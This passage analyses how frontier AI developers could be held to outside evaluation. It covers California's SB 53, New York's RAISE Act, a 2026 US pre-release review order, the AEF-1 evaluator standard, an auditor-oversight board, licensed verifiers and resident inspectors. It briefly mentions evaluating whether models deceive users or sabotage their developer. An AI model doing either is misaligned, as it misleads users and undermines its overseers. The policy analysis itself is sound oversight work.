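California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly makes developers keep their own promises. It applies most fully to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks. The plan must describe how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved.

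A company can comply with California's SB 53 by reporting that no outsider was involved. A draft of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before it passed. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly independent audits.

The law still gives outside challenge some support. If a company's plan promises that an outsider will test each major model, breaking the promise is now illegal, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The company can change the plan, but it must publish the change and justify it, so it can no longer drop the promise quietly.

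SB 53 also helps overseers get information. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

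New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's examiners already know how to recognize a good validation, but they will need new colleagues who understand AI.

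Neither state chooses or pays an evaluator, or gives one the right to see a model. Their laws have moderate influence because the duties are binding but the penalties are small. A $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. Bad publicity and the risk of losing a later lawsuit probably matter more to such a company than the fine.

### US government access before release

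In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government evaluate their new models before release. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that officials had renegotiated agreements from the Biden years. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review for "covered frontier models". He had revoked Biden's order on AI 17 months earlier, on his first day back in office, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

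The order lets the government see a model up to 30 days before its release. The 20 business days in the European code are about as long, but they are meant as a minimum rather than a maximum. Developers don't have to take part, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The government chooses its own testers and pays them from taxes. CAISI and the agencies it can consult have knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons that no private evaluator could legally hold. The framework is therefore strongest on competence, at least for threats to national security. Government testers may focus less on models that deceive their users, or on risks inside the company before it plans a release.

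Government testers have mixed incentives. They don't depend on the developer for their next contract. But EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises the June order as an attempt to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation as well as protect computer systems. An official who delays an American model may have to explain to superiors why a Chinese competitor got ahead. Officials may also be unusually strict with a company that is quarrelling with the administration.

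The framework does not explicitly require anyone to act on the findings, but the export controls that Commerce imposed on Anthropic ten days later show that the government can act when it wants to. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Unlike most licensing systems, it does not tell applicants what they have to show. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

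The government can reasonably keep particular weaknesses secret, but secrecy about the rules is much harder to defend. If the rules are secret, a developer can't know which test result would delay its model, and the public can't know whether officials ignored such a result. The government could publish the risks it tests for, the level of danger that would lead it to object, and which official decides, without revealing any attacks.

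### AEF-1

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party evaluations, sets minimum conditions on access, pay and conflicts of interest. Evaluators are in a stronger position when they insist on these conditions together. If a developer offers only two days with a heavily restricted model, an evaluator acting alone may accept for fear that a rival will. If all the respected evaluators refuse those terms, the developer has to improve them or go without an evaluation that readers trust.

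The standard helps with incentives and with competence, because evaluators need access to use their skills. It can't make a developer let evaluators in or fix the problems they find. A developer can also hire an evaluator from outside the forum, unless a law or a large customer requires the standard.

Others could easily give AEF-1 that force. The White House accord does not define an independent evaluator, and the six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. At those meetings, they could adopt AEF-1 for their external auditors. The AI Office could ask a company that failed to find an evaluator whether its offer had met AEF-1.

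### A body that oversees the auditors

No one regularly checks the evaluators' work under any of these arrangements. US accounting firms reviewed one another until 2002, which left a similar gap. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises.

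The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit listed companies. It registers the firms, sets standards for their work, inspects them and can punish them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms with listed clients at least every three years. Inspectors pick particular audits, often the riskiest, and read the auditor's working papers to see whether the evidence supports the opinion. The board publishes the deficiencies it finds in those audits, but it keeps criticism of the firm's general quality controls secret if the firm corrects the problem within twelve months, which gives the firm a strong reason to do so.

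Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. The companies also fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects those auditors, through a compulsory fee based on each company's market value, so no company can cut the board's income by complaining about an inspection.

In 2023, inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected. In 2024 the figure was 39%. Inspectors deliberately choose difficult audits, so these figures aren't representative of all audits, and a company's accounts can be correct even if the auditor did too little to check them.

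Studies suggest that inspection improves audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. In a 2016 paper, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with others who could expect an inspection. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Lamoreaux found no such differences before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the countries simply had different kinds of auditor.

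Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied investors' reactions instead. Share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor was subject to public oversight, which suggests that investors trusted the numbers more. Because auditors came under oversight at different times, the researchers could separate its effect from general market changes. Both studies measure audit quality indirectly, but their findings agree.

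An AI version would weaken evaluators' financial dependence on their clients, since an evaluator who went easy on a client would risk exposure by someone the client doesn't pay. It would not by itself give evaluators any access, but the board could help by forbidding registered evaluators to publish conclusions that their access can't support.

Staff at such a board might also want jobs with the firms they inspect. In accounting, KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. It then reworked some of those audits to avoid criticism. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle a case over this and cheating on internal training exams. An AI oversight board would need to guard its inspection plans, and the cooling-off rules already discussed would also matter.

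The main objection is that accounting has detailed, settled rules and AI evaluation doesn't. An inspector can say that an accountant should have counted the stock in a warehouse, but it is much less clear how many simulated scenarios an evaluator should run before concluding that a model won't sabotage its developer. If the board wrote strict rules now, it might force evaluators to use methods that new models soon make useless.

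I think the reply is good enough to justify starting small.

The first inspections could cover things that don't go out of date, such as whether the evaluators ran the tests they reported, read enough transcripts, disclosed their conflicts of interest and stated how much they took on trust. This would catch careless or dishonest work, though not a poor choice of test.

Inspections also wouldn't take many people. Suppose evaluators complete 30 major evaluations a year and two inspectors examine ten of them, each spending three weeks per evaluation. That is 60 person-weeks, a little more than one full-time job.

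### Licensed private verifiers

Another proposal would let private firms do most of the regulating. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

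A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a voluntary form of outside challenge. As introduced, it would have given developers some protection in lawsuits if a state-approved body had certified their models. The bill stalled that year. The protection would have attracted developers, but it would also have weakened the courts as one of the few outside sources of pressure on them.

Private verifiers would make the government less dependent on developers for expertise, because they could pay salaries that a civil service can't. They could also develop new tests faster than an agency can write rules. But they would depend on developers for money, and each developer would choose its own verifier.

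Critics therefore expect verifiers to compete by being lenient, as auditors did in Gujarat, where the state also certified them. Supporters reply that a verifier won't risk a valuable licence to please one client. That depends on how likely the verifier is to be caught and lose the licence. If leniency brings in an extra $2 million and the licence is worth $20 million, leniency is profitable when the chance of losing the licence is below 10%.

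Waiting for a catastrophe to expose a bad verifier would give a far lower chance of detection than that, so the government would have to repeat some of the verifications. If it repeated one in five, and each repeat exposed leniency half the time, the chance of detection would be 10%, which is barely enough. The scheme could work with more frequent checks, or with a public body assigning the verifiers. But the government would then need capable testers of its own, so it would save less on expertise than supporters hope.

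### Inspectors who work at the developer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. At least two inspectors typically work at each site. They watch tests, read the plant's records of problems and talk to operators. They can't shut down a reactor on their own authority, but they report to superiors who can order it.

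The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long required nuclear plant operators to give its resident inspectors immediate access, equivalent to that of a regular employee, once they have met the usual security and safety requirements. The operator must provide an office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The operator pays for inspection through fees that the NRC sets, but it can't remove an inspector for writing a critical report.

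The six METR employees in Anthropic's offices are the nearest equivalent in AI, but they are there only with Anthropic's permission. Inspectors with a legal right to stay would not depend on the developer for access. They would also depend on it less for information, because they could notice a worrying project before anyone decided whether to report it. This would be especially valuable for models that a company uses internally and never releases.

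Resident inspectors would still need the developer's tools and its employees' explanations. They might also come to think like the people around them, as Kwak argued that bank regulators do. This is the most serious objection to resident inspectors, and the nuclear record shows that their presence doesn't guarantee that problems are caught. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Resident inspectors had worked there while the damage developed. Managers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also let the plant run about six weeks past the date by which their staff had first wanted it inspected.

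The NRC responds by limiting how long an inspector stays at one plant, normally to seven years, and by sending other specialists for particular inspections. AI inspectors should probably move sooner, perhaps after two years, even though each move would waste some knowledge of the company. A colleague who has never worked at the company could also read their notes and ask why they dropped a concern. The Davis-Besse case is a reason to add such a reviewer but a weak argument for removing the inspectors, because occasional visitors would have been even less likely to notice the leak.

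Placing two inspectors at each of five developers would take ten people. METR's total staff was 35 in the summer of 2026. A government could start with the two or three companies that have the most capable internal models. It would need a law to do so, because without one a company could ask an inspector to leave and would still control the access the inspector was supposed to secure.
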